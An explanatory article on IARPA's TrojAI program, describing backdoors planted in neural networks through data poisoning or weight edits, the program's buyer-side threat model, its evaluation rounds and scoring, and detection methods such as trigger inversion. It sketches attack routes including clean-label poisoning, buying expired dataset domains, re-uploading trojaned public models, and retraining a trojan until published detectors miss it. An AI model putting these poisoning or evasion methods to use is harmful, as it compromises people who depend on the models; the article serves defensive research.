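# The IARPA TrojAI program and how the US government judged the threat of trojans in AI models

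## What a trojan in an AI model is, and how the TrojAI program worked

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, was a US government research program on hidden malicious behavior in AI models. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, which pays outside laboratories and companies to work on problems the intelligence agencies expect to face. Between 2020 and 2024, IARPA's contractors wrote software that inspects a finished model and estimates whether someone has tampered with it, and later wrote software that repairs tampered models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), states that government and laboratory staff built 19,264 models for the program's tests, roughly half of them containing trojans.

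These models are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "stop sign". A training procedure sets these numbers by adjusting them over many passes through labeled examples until the outputs match the labels. An engineer can print out every weight of the finished model and still not know how it will classify a picture nobody has tried, so a trojan can go unnoticed.

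A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model and that stays inactive until a chosen feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the trojan.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

IARPA explained the danger with an example about traffic signs. It appears in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, an early IARPA web page on the program, and at greater length in the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited research teams to apply. A developer trains a model for a self-driving car to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An adversary with access to the training data adds a few pictures of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labeled "speed limit sign". The model learns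 from these pictures along with the rest. It still labels an ordinary stop sign correctly, because nearly every stop sign in the data had the right label, but it labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. Anyone who sticks a yellow note on a real stop sign can then make the car drive through the junction without stopping.

Planting a trojan by altering the examples that a model trains on is called data poisoning, though the Army Research Office used the phrase for a wider class of attacks, including those that merely make a model perform badly. Reese and colleagues mention attacks that succeeded by altering only 0.005 percent of the training data, or one example in 20,000. In a clean-label attack, which is harder to spot, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. An attacker with access to the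 finished model can instead edit its weights directly.

A yellow square is a good trigger for the attacker because it is rare on real stop signs, so the trojan is unlikely to activate by accident during testing, and because the attacker can add one at any time with a sticky note. Other triggers occur naturally. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the later program page, gives a military example in which a model classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues, and a trojan makes it classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Since the patch is already in use, the adversary only has to know when it will be in view.

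Planting a trojan takes little skill. Mike Wolmetz is a research manager at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which helped test the program's detectors. In APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, he described a trial in which one of the laboratory's researchers took only hours to train a backdoor into a copy of a popular vision network. The network then classified people who wore a particular trigger as teddy bears. Wolmetz called the backdoor completely undetectable for the time being.

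### Errors that resemble trojans

A model that misreads stop signs may contain a trojan, or it may just be poorly trained. If its training pictures included few stop signs at dusk, it will get some of them wrong at dusk, even though nobody chose that error or plans to exploit it. The two cases are easy to distinguish for anyone who knows how the model was made, but much harder for someone who has only the model. Reese and colleagues write that when a network consistently misclassifies one category of input, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a trojan or bad training.

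Adversarial examples are even harder to distinguish from trojans. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker crafts to fool a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a change to the picture, sometimes static too faint for a human to see, that makes the model give the wrong answer. Kiran Karra, an engineer at APL, says that a trojan enters during training, whereas an adversarial example exploits the model later, while it is in use. But the effect can be identical. Some adversarial examples are large, visible patches that work from different angles, so a patch on a stop sign that makes a model label it "speed limit sign" could be either a trojan's trigger or an adversarial example.

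The Army Research Office expected adversarial examples to turn up as false alarms, and its solicitation proposed ways to make such false alarms rarer. The evaluators would train the test models with the best published defenses against adversarial examples, and they would use triggers above a minimum size that worked under varied lighting and viewing angles. In the first stage, each trigger would also have to make the model assign pictures of every class to the same wrong class, which few accidental weaknesses do. These measures only partly helped. Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major issue throughout, and that the teams had to build filters to remove them. False positives are hard to avoid because intent and history define a trojan, and a detector can examine only the finished weights and the model's behavior.

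Research on trojans in AI models was still new when IARPA began planning the program. Reese and colleagues trace the field to *BadNets* (2017), which presented image classifiers that did well on test data but misread a stop sign when it carried a simple visual trigger. *BadNets* also showed that a backdoor could survive transfer learning, in which a developer retrains an existing model a little for a new job.

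*Neural Cleanse* (2019) was the landmark paper on defending against trojans. Its method works out, for each class a model can output, what change to a picture would make the model choose that class. It then compares these reconstructed triggers to judge whether the model has a backdoor. The paper also proposed removing a backdoor by retraining the model to ignore the trigger or by cutting out the neurons that respond to it.

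The Army Research Office cited the *Neural Cleanse* work as relevant but judged it insufficient for the program. Researchers had so far searched for triggers at fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower left corner of every image, but a sticky note on a stop sign appears in a different part of each picture and may be tilted or in shadow.

### Who ran the program, and when

IARPA posted a draft solicitation on December 7, 2018, and asked industry for comments by January 4, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) described the aim as checking whether adversaries were interfering with the training of the government's own AI tools. Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) mentions a second planned project to protect the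 identity of people whose images appear in training data.

IARPA briefed prospective bidders at a proposers' day on February 26, 2019. The Army Research Office, its contracting partner, issued the final solicitation on May 2 and accepted full proposals until July 25. The original plan was for a base year and an optional second year. The program started in 2020 under Jeff Alstott, its first manager. In 2022 IARPA extended it into a second phase, which covered more kinds of AI and added the task of removing trojans as well as detecting them. The last rounds date from late 2024. The final report came out on January 23, 2026, with Kristopher Reese, the later program manager, as first author.

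Four organizations led the research teams, which the program called performers: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, the nonprofit research institute SRI International, and the government contractor Peraton. Peraton acquired the contractor Perspecta in 2021, but the team's leaderboard entries kept the Perspecta name. Researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and several other universities worked with the four organizations. Most of the teams' detectors used one of two strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's parameters, and trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a trojan.

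A separate test and evaluation team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built the test models and scored the results. NIST's partners were APL, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. The Army Research Office had wanted the performers to work as one group, with weekly calls and open code, and wrote that they were not competing against each other. But a public ranking encourages competition, and Reese and colleagues describe the resulting environment as competitive but transparent.

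### How a round worked

The program ran in rounds, each a dated test with its own task, set of models and leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after a preliminary "round0", with names such as image-classification-jun2020 and cyber-git-dec2024. The first dated round, from June 2020, is the simplest to follow.

The evaluators began by building 1,200 models. According to NIST's *image classification jun2020*, each model's task was to sort synthetic street signs into five classes. The evaluators made the training pictures by pasting an artificial sign onto a street scene. To put a trojan in a model, they also pasted a colored polygon onto some of the signs and relabeled those pictures as the class they wanted the trojan to produce. They also varied the design of the networks. NIST's *Round 1 Training Dataset* lists three standard architectures: Inception-v3,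 DenseNet-121 and ResNet50. The solicitation had called for different training data for each model and a different trigger for each trojaned one, so that nobody could win by memorizing a single pattern.

Building good test models took a lot of work. A detector might flag a model with many ordinary errors because of those errors rather than a trojan, so the evaluators set accuracy requirements for release. By the end of the program they had 28,235 leftover models, more than they had released. These either missed the requirements or were surplus from making trojaned models in bulk.

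About half the models across the program carried a trojan, although the Army Research Office had sketched later stages in which only 2 percent would. An even split is convenient for scoring, but a real buyer would presumably meet trojans far less often. This affects how to interpret the scores, because a larger share of a detector's alarms are false when trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 models are trojaned, it flags 500 models, and 50 of those are clean. If only 20 are trojaned, it flags 116, and 98 of those are clean.

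The evaluators then divided the models into three sets. In June 2020 they published a training set of 1,000 models and told the teams which ones had trojans, so they could develop and calibrate their detectors. They kept a test set of 100 models on government machines for the official scores, and held back another 100 as a check on the test set. The check was necessary because teams could submit roughly every twelve hours and use each score to adjust their detectors, improving their results by trial and error without seeing the test models. A detector tuned this way would do worse on the holdout set. This was not widespread in the first round. In NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the evaluators announced that several teams had met the target on the holdout set too.

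In later rounds, the evaluators deliberately provided far fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned. They did this because no buyer of a model will have a thousand labeled examples of what they are looking for.

Sequestered evaluation means testing software on hidden models held on government machines. According to NIST's *Submission*, a team packed its detector, with the code and libraries it needed, into a single file called a container and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server copied the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from its host machine, with no network connection. The server then ran the detector on the hidden models one at a time. For each model, the detector had to write a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model was trojaned. If it ran out of time or wrote something unreadable, NIST entered 0.5.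 During official runs, NIST also suppressed the detector's log messages because a team could have used them to leak information about the hidden models.

The arrangement made the performers' work harder. Research code is often difficult to run without its author, and fixing a container that crashed on NIST's server could take several slow rounds of uploading and waiting. The evaluators considered sending the test models to the teams instead, but rejected the idea because people could then examine the models by hand. IARPA wanted a tool that an organization could use without an expert's help on a finished model it had received from someone else.

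Results appeared on a public leaderboard, a web page that listed each team's best score and all its other submissions. Teams without a contract could also enter if they named a contact at an institution. Fewer did so than IARPA had hoped, although researchers elsewhere used the published models. NIST's *Results* cautions that a score applies only to the dataset used to produce it and does not measure how good a detector is in general.

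### Scoring a detector

In the early rounds, the program scored detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning a low probability to what turns out to be true. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is trojaned, the penalty is −ln(p) when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The score for a round is the average penalty over all the test models, and lower is better.

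If a detector assigns a clean model a 0.5 probability of containing a trojan, its penalty is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 0.9, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.30. At 1.0, it is −ln(0), which is infinite, so a single such answer ruins the detector's average however good the others are. The solicitation set a target of halving the distance between guessing and a perfect score. With half the models trojaned, guessing scores 0.693 and a perfect detector scores 0, so the pass mark was 0.347.

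Teams soon learned to clip their detectors' answers, which meant keeping the stated probabilities from getting too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a detector examines 100 models and is right about 90 and wrong about 10. If it always states 0.99 or 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for each correct answer and 4.61 for each wrong one, and the average of 0.47 fails. Clipping the answers to 0.90 and 0.10 changes the penalties to 0.11 and 2.30. The average drops to 0.33, which passes, even though the detector finds the same trojans.

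Cross-entropy rightly penalizes a detector that reports 99 percent confidence but is wrong one time in ten, since a user who acts on its probabilities needs them to be accurate. But Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right about which models had trojans, even though their probabilities were badly calibrated. They also report that teams spent significant time adjusting the probabilities to improve their scores, which took effort away from the search for trojans.

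The program eventually made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main measure for detection. The curve plots the share of trojaned models that a detector catches against the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

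Suppose a detector gives three clean models scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three trojaned models scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned models at 0.70 and 0.90 score higher than all three clean models, which makes six correctly ordered pairs. The trojaned model at 0.40 scores higher than the clean ones at 0.10 and 0.30, which adds two. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

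ROC-AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. Suppose the same detector had given the clean models 0.91, 0.93 and 0.96 and the trojaned ones 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. The ranking is unchanged, so the ROC-AUC is still 0.89, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.46 to 1.40, twice what guessing would score. The two measures also disagreed, less sharply, in real entries. In the holdout results that NIST posted for the first round, a team called trojaicy had a ROC-AUC of 0.895 but missed the cross-entropy target with 0.399.

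The change to ROC-AUC made the scores less useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular model. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks a batch of models, but someone judging a single model needs a threshold, which even a high ROC-AUC does not supply. In the example with scores above 0.9, a user who treated anything over 0.5 as trojaned would have rejected all six models. A high ROC-AUC from the program is best read as evidence that a detector picks up some real trace of trojans, not that it is ready for use. Ranking is not relevant to removing trojans, so the program used a separate score called fidelity for those rounds.

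### The models by family

The 19,264 models fall into six families. The count below includes the training, test and holdout sets from each round in Reese and colleagues' dataset list. Sizes are rounded.

| Family | Rounds | Models | Size of weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 1,042 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 208 |
| Text tasks | 6 | 6,882 | 1,088 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 815 |
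| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | 61 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 44 |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | 3,259 |

Object detection means locating several things in one picture and drawing a box around each. The text tasks are narrow, such as judging whether a review is favorable or picking out the names in a sentence. Reinforcement learning trains a model to act in a simulated world by rewarding good outcomes. The cybersecurity models classify files or network traffic, in most rounds as harmless or malicious. One image classification round and one language model round tested trojan removal.

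Image classification and the narrow text tasks made up 71 percent of all the models. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made up 1 percent of the models but a quarter of the stored data. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and even the smaller ones took so much computing power to train that the evaluators planted trojans in existing public models instead of training their own from scratch. The first language model round, in April 2024, had only 12 hidden test models, so the ranking of a single model could change a score substantially. If half of them were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model to rank, and placing one trojaned model at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top would have lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.17.

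## The threat model: a finished model from a supplier who may be hostile

TrojAI's evaluators always gave a detector a finished model and had it estimate how likely the model was to contain a trojan. IARPA and the Army Research Office chose this task over others, such as finding poisoned pictures in a training set or catching a trigger as it arrives, because of how they expected government agencies to acquire AI. In their threat model, a customer receives a model from a supplier who may be hostile or careless. The customer cannot check how the supplier made the model and must decide whether to deploy it.

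Most of this was already in the draft that IARPA posted in December 2018. Nextgov quoted a passage in which officials called modern training datasets "impractical to clean or monitor". Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI* described a program for models that had already been trained. The full argument is in the May 2019 solicitation, W911NF-19-S-0012.

### Why the buyer has to inspect the model itself

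The Army Research Office explained why a buyer cannot count on any of three defenses that it called obvious: keeping outsiders away from the training data, cleaning the data before training, and protecting the finished model from later changes.

The training data are too large, and come from too many people, to secure. The solicitation mentions crowdsourced datasets with a billion entries. A person who checked one entry per second without a break would need almost 32 years, and would still miss a clean-label attack. Later research suggested the problem was worse. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Will Pearce pointed out that some large datasets sit on many separate web servers, whose addresses occasionally expire and go up for sale. Without breaking into anything, an attacker can buy an expired address and put altered pictures there. Developers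 who still trust the address then download those pictures into their training data.

Careful developers can also inherit a trojan, because many start from a public model and a trojan in it can survive transfer learning. A buyer who does no training depends entirely on the supplier. The Army Research Office warned of vendors and model repositories that are "malicious, compromised or incompetent", so a model can be dangerous even if its supplier is not hostile. Someone could also alter a sound model in the vendor's storage or on its way to the customer. This was speculative in 2019, but Reese and colleagues cite later work by the security company Wiz, whose researchers got unauthorized access to private models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. The same weaknesses would have let an intruder change the models.

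Kiran Karra of Johns Hopkins APL made the argument in 2020, saying that the best models are so expensive to train that people buy them ready-made, and that those who train their own usually use somebody else's data. He expected the supply chain to always have vulnerabilities. The buyer's last chance to find a trojan is therefore between delivery and deployment, and the program concentrated on that stage.

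The argument is stronger for some models than for others. The Army Research Office called cleaning the data impractical, but GCN's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) reported it as impossible. The difference matters to an agency that orders a small classifier of, say, ship types, because the agency could supply the pictures itself, have two people check every label and require the contractor to keep training records. That might well cost less than building a reliable trojan detector. The agency has no such option for a language model trained on much of the public internet. Reese and colleagues recommend defenses at every stage of the supply chain, including checks on where data and models came from, rather than relying on inspection alone.

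### The soldier, the civilian and the patch

Intelligence agencies had their own reasons to worry about image classifiers. FedTech's *Intelligence Community Searches for Ways to Protect AI from Tampering* (2019) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was promoting computer vision and that the CIA was looking to machine learning to help it sift through large volumes of data. But the founding documents used a stop sign to explain trojans. Neither the solicitation nor IARPA's early web page includes the example of a soldier whose military patch makes a classifier label him a civilian. IARPA added that example to its later program page and repeated it in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024).

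IARPA specified that the trigger in all such attacks must be rare in normal use. If a share q of ordinary photographs contains the trigger, a buyer who tests the model on n random photographs will see no trigger with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the patch, a test on 1,000 photographs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. If one in 100 shows it, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 23,000, and the buyer can expect the model to label about ten soldiers as civilians.

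The "military patch" in the example must therefore be a particular patch that seldom appears in the buyer's pictures, such as the badge of a small unit or one that the adversary issues for a single operation. Most soldiers in fatigues wear a patch of some kind, so a classifier with a trojan triggered by any patch would fail its first test. An adversary who can decide which troops wear the particular patch can control this trigger as fully as a sticky note.

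Triggers are rare, which also explains why the program did not rely on more testing. Ten mislabeled soldiers in a test of 1,000 pictures could easily pass as ordinary errors unless someone noticed that all ten wore the same badge. If a trigger appears once in 10,000 pictures, the buyer would need about 30,000 pictures for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

### What the attacker and the defender have

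The attacker in the program's threat model can interfere at any point before delivery, either by poisoning the training data (with or without false labels) or by editing the weights. The Army Research Office did not expect the method to affect detection much, and it ruled out detectors that depended on knowing the method. The attacker also picks the trigger and the wrong answer the model gives when the trigger is present, and harm means that wrong answer. A poisoned model that simply performed badly did not count as trojaned, and a buyer could presumably discover its faults through ordinary testing.

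The defender has white-box access, meaning a full view of the model's internals. The Army Research Office wanted this to match what a customer who had bought or commissioned a model might receive: the weights, the network design, the source code and the compiled program. A detector could run the model on any inputs it chose, and might also be given some untampered inputs. The plan was to provide 100 of these for each class in the first stage and fewer later, possibly none for some classes.

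The defender does not have the training data, training records, or an input known to contain the trigger. A detector also could not compare the hidden test models with each other, because it had to examine each one separately.

Unlike a real buyer, however, the research teams received labeled reference models and were told what kind of trigger to look for. In the first stage, the Army Research Office specified a single-color polygon with no more than 12 sides, covering between 2 and 25 percent of the object. It promised to describe the range of possible triggers at the start of every round, though it would not list the actual ones. A buyer facing a real adversary would have to guess whether the trigger was a colored shape, a change of lighting over the whole picture or something else.

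### What the program left out

The largest omission was searching the training data for poison, although methods for this already existed. The Army Research Office cited two papers from 2018, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, which use a model's internal representations of its training examples to find suspicious groups among them. It set them aside because the buyer would not have the data. It also set aside *SentiNet* (2018), which checks whether a particular input contains a trigger, because the buyer would have no such input to check. Reese and colleagues also say that buyers can often see little or none of the training data, though they mention that the program did limited work on searching it.

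The program also excluded backdoors in a model's architecture, which is the number of layers in the network, what each layer computes and how they connect. An attacker can hide a backdoor there, for example by modifying an activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Reese and colleagues argue that a buyer can find such a change by reading the network's definition. Most models use well-known published designs, so the supplier would have to justify any departure from them. The program concentrated on trojans in the weights because nobody can find those by reading.

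This reasoning holds for a standard network such as ResNet50, because the buyer can compare the delivered definition with the published one line by line. It is less convincing for a custom design, because the buyer commissioned it to differ from the standard and the supplier will have a plausible explanation for each difference. Reese and colleagues themselves describe architecture backdoors as "highly insidious" in their review of earlier research. No round tested whether buyers, or software acting for them, would catch such a backdoor.

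The third omission was human review. A detector had to classify a model without anyone looking at the model's inputs and outputs. According to Nextgov, the 2018 draft called for software that could scan about 1,000 models a day with no human interaction, which leaves less than a minute and a half for each. The first stage allowed more time, with 100 models in 24 hours, or about 15 minutes each. Reese and colleagues attribute the rule to the threat model, in which someone else builds the model and automated tools then evaluate it. Researchers could still use their own judgment while developing a detector, because the rule applied only once the detector was running on the hidden models.

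The rule made the tests fair and repeatable, but it suits some buyers better than others. A repository that hosts many thousands of models needs an automatic scanner. An agency about to put one classifier into a weapon or a surveillance system could give an analyst a month to study it. The analyst would also have more evidence than a probability, because trigger inversion, as Reese and colleagues point out, produces a reconstructed trigger that a person can examine. If the trigger reconstructed from a classifier of soldiers looked something like a unit badge, the analyst would learn a great deal, but the program's detection scores did not take such evidence into account.

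The Army Research Office also excluded two simpler methods. Detectors were not allowed to try every possible trigger, and the evaluators planned to make the range of triggers so large that this would take too long anyway. Detectors were also not allowed to check whether a model exactly matched a trusted, untampered copy. The solicitation gives no reason for excluding this comparison beyond the general rule that detectors should judge a model on its own, without its history.

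### From outsourced training to public downloads

The final report still focuses on a customer who outsources training. Reese and colleagues describe a third party that develops the model and a procurement office that has to validate it. But they also consider an attacker who has no dealings with the victim. This attacker downloads a popular model from a site like Hugging Face, retrains it to add a trojan and uploads it again under a similar name. Some users will download the altered copy by mistake, and it may spread widely. Researchers demonstrated this deception with a model called PoisonGPT. The solicitation had already mentioned malicious repositories, but only in one sentence that didn't describe how such an attack would work.

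A hostile contractor knows the customer and probably the mission, and can choose a trigger to suit, such as the patch. Someone who uploads an altered model to a public site doesn't know who will use it or for what, so the trigger has to be useful whoever the target is, and the trojan may have to survive retraining by whoever downloads the model. But this attack costs little, because the expensive part of the training is already done.

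The defender also benefits, because the original model is usually still online. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the evaluators had made the test models by retraining a single source model, because a detector could subtract the source model's weights and look for anything odd in the difference. A difference doesn't prove that someone has inserted a trojan, since thousands of people retrain public models for honest purposes. But a user who wanted the original and finds that the file differs from it can delete the file and download the right one. The solicitation's ban on comparing a model with a trusted copy made sense for a model built to order, which has no earlier version, but it rules out the most obvious check for a public download.

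The rounds covered both situations, though mostly because of computing costs. The evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, which gave the models very different weights and made the problem harder. Reese and colleagues also call this more realistic, and for a contractor's model it may be. The large language model and object detection rounds, in which the evaluators started from public models and altered them, come closer to the case of a public download.

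Reese and colleagues widen the threat model further. An organization that trains a model in-house can still end up with a trojan, because it will probably use internet data that it cannot fully check. An employee with legitimate access could also plant one. These additions bring nearly every buyer and developer into the threat model. The case for inspecting finished models therefore applies more widely, but the original picture of a hostile supplier becomes a less useful guide to who would attack and why.

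### Buyers who never receive the weights

All the program's detectors needed the model's weights. In 2019 it was reasonable to assume a buyer would have them, because an image classifier for government use was typically delivered as a file. But OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 as online services, where customers send text and get text back while the weights stay on the company's computers. Reese and colleagues write that they could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

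Their report's section on hosted AI services treats them mainly as targets for intruders, who might steal or alter many customers' models at once. The report recommends that providers improve their security and submit to continuous audits, but it does not explain how a customer could inspect a hosted model for trojans. The provider could run a detector on the customer's behalf, but the customer would then have to take the word of a supplier who, under the threat model, may be hostile.

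Reese and colleagues mention one defense by outside researchers that works without the weights. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to set out its reasoning, then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. If a trigger has made the model jump to the attacker's answer, the two may not match. Because the method works on one question at a time while the model is in use, it could detect a trojan when it is triggered, but it cannot clear a model before deployment, which was the program's purpose.

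A government buyer has some bargaining power. It can require delivery of the weights in its contract, or use only models whose weights are public. The white-box assumption is best understood as a condition of purchase, because an agency without access to the weights can use almost nothing the program developed.

### The shrinking training sets

The large sets of labeled training models in the early rounds were unrealistic, so the program released fewer models over time. The table below gives some of the set sizes from Reese and colleagues.

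| Round | Published training models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | 384 | 48 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
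| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

The sharpest cut came between March and April 2021, when the training set for the same kind of task fell from 1,656 models to 48. After that the sizes rose and fell. Reese and colleagues say the smallest set, one clean and one trojaned model, tested whether a general detector could adjust to a new task from so few examples. But the only two-model training set in their list of datasets belongs to the October 2024 round, which was about removing trojans from language models. The smallest training set for a detection round has 11 models. The solicitation had outlined a stricter stage with three reference models, all clean, but no training set in the list has three models. Such a stage is closest to the position of a real buyer, who may have a few trusted models but no known example of the adversary's work.

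A buyer who lacks examples could build them. Planting trojans is easy, so an agency could train a few hundred small classifiers, put trojans in half of them and calibrate a detector on the full set. NIST did roughly this for the teams. The approach is affordable for small image classifiers but very expensive for large language models. It also works only if the agency's trojans resemble the adversary's, which the agency would have to guess.

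How much this matters depends on the type of detector. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, the condition a real buyer is least likely to meet. They also found that a detector built for one type of AI often failed on another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt. Practice on the thousands of image classifiers from earlier rounds was therefore of limited help to a team with only 11 language models to learn from.

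### An attacker who does not respond

In ordinary computer security, malware writers test their software against the available scanners before releasing it. The attackers in TrojAI never tested their trojans against the teams' detectors in this way. The evaluators kept the hidden models unchanged throughout each round, while the teams had months to improve their detectors against them. The Army Research Office put the development of new attacks, including ones designed to evade detection, outside the program's scope. It said that if anyone else published such an attack, the evaluators could include it in a later round.

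The evaluators adapted to the detectors between rounds, but a real attacker could adapt faster and go further. They changed how they wrote triggers for language models after an early set proved too easy to find. Before the November 2023 round on malware classifiers, they tried existing detection methods on their own trojans to make the round difficult. IARPA wanted the teams to publish their detectors' source code under a license that let anyone use it. An attacker could download a detector, run it on a trojaned model and keep retraining the model until the detector no longer flagged it.

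The evaluators' quality standards also favored the detectors by usually admitting only trojans that worked reliably. For the language model round of April 2024, every trigger in a trojaned model had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker might accept a much lower rate if the trigger will appear many times, since one success could be enough. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on models that had failed the standard. In a question-answering round, detectors did almost as well on the weaker trojans, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. But in the language model round, four detectors with perfect scores on the official test set had widely varying results on models with less reliable trojans. Nobody had designed those models to escape detection, so an attacker who tuned a trojan against the published detectors would probably do better.

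## Image rounds, 2020 to 2023

The program began with image classifiers because researchers had already studied attacks on them closely, and because a picture consists of numbers that software can adjust by tiny amounts. A detector with access to the model's weights can calculate how a slight change in each pixel's color would raise or lower the model's confidence in a given class. These rates of change form the gradient. By following the gradient through many small steps, software can find a change to a picture that makes the model give a chosen answer. Attackers craft adversarial examples this way, and a defender can use the same method to search for a trigger.

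The evaluators ran five detection rounds on image classifiers between June 2020 and September 2022, and two on object detection models, in August 2022 and February 2023. Trigger inversion performed best in the early rounds. Weight analysis overtook it in September 2022, but did much worse on the last set of object detection models.

### Signs, polygons and color filters

As in the first round, the evaluators placed artificial traffic signs on street scenes, used a colored polygon as the trigger, and gave the poisoned pictures a false label. Reese and colleagues mention Cityscapes, a public set of street photographs, as a source of backgrounds. Because the signs were artificial, the evaluators could add as many classes as they wanted. The first round had five, and some models in September 2022 had 120. The evaluators also varied the amount of simulated fog and rain. Training one of these classifiers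 took 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

In December 2020 the evaluators used adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly crafts inputs to fool the unfinished model and trains it to label them correctly. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes all 1,008 published models from that round as adversarially trained. Such a model is harder to fool with a crafted patch, so a patch that fools it is more likely to be a planted trigger.

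The simplest trigger, a global one, made the model assign pictures of every class to the same wrong class. To find it, a detector can take a mixed batch of pictures and, for each class, search for one small change that would make the model assign the whole batch to that class. A model with 20 classes needs 20 such searches.

A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class. The evaluators also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon. A detector that searches with a batch of images from mixed classes will probably miss the trigger, because it affects only one image in 20. A detector therefore has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, and 20 classes form 380 pairs.

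Position-dependent triggers work only in one part of the picture, such as the bottom left of the sign. They undermine detectors that test a candidate trigger by pasting it in random places, since even the real trigger would fail most of those tests. Color-dependent triggers work in only one color. If only a red polygon activates the trojan, a detector that reconstructs the polygon in blue will measure no effect and may discard the correct shape.

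The evaluators also put up to four triggers in one model, each with its own effect. For example, a red polygon could make the model label class 2 images as class 3, while a blue polygon made it label them as class 4. This can confuse detectors that look for a single class that differs from the rest, because several classes differ. Reese and colleagues call four a practical limit, since adding more triggers risked causing ordinary misclassifications.

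Color filters, which the evaluators called Instagram triggers, change the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tone. They were a challenge for trigger inversion because most search methods assumed that a trigger was a compact patch, and a filter has no specific location.

### Trigger inversion

The standard form of trigger inversion comes from *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper on trojan defense. The detector starts with some clean pictures and a target class t. It then searches for a mask m, which sets how strongly to alter each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern p, which supplies the new colors. Together they turn a picture x into an altered picture x′:

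x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where the mask is 0, the picture stays as it was, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it. The detector follows the gradient to find the mask and pattern that minimize this total:

average loss of f(x′) for class t + λ · (sum of the values in m)

The loss is low when the model f assigns the altered pictures to class t, and the sum is low when the mask covers little of the picture. The number λ sets the weight given to the size of the mask.

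The search can find a mask for any class, even in a clean model. But making a clean model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign usually requires covering much of the sign, whereas a small polygon is enough in a trojaned model. The detector therefore repeats the search for every class and checks whether one mask is abnormally small.

Suppose the masks for five classes cover 60, 70, 75, 80 and 9 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 61, and their median is 10. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies this median distance by about 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 14.8 pixels. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median by more than twice this amount. The 9-pixel mask is smaller by about four times this amount, so the detector reports a trojan.

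Running a full search for every class, or every pair of classes, takes a long time. A team at Purdue University, which worked with Peraton, developed K-Arm, which searches in short bursts. After each burst it picks the next class, favoring those whose masks are small or shrinking fast. It also makes some choices at random so that it doesn't abandon the right class after a slow start. In one of the program's models, the true target's mask was still larger than many others after several bursts, but it eventually became the smallest. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with methods that search every class in full.

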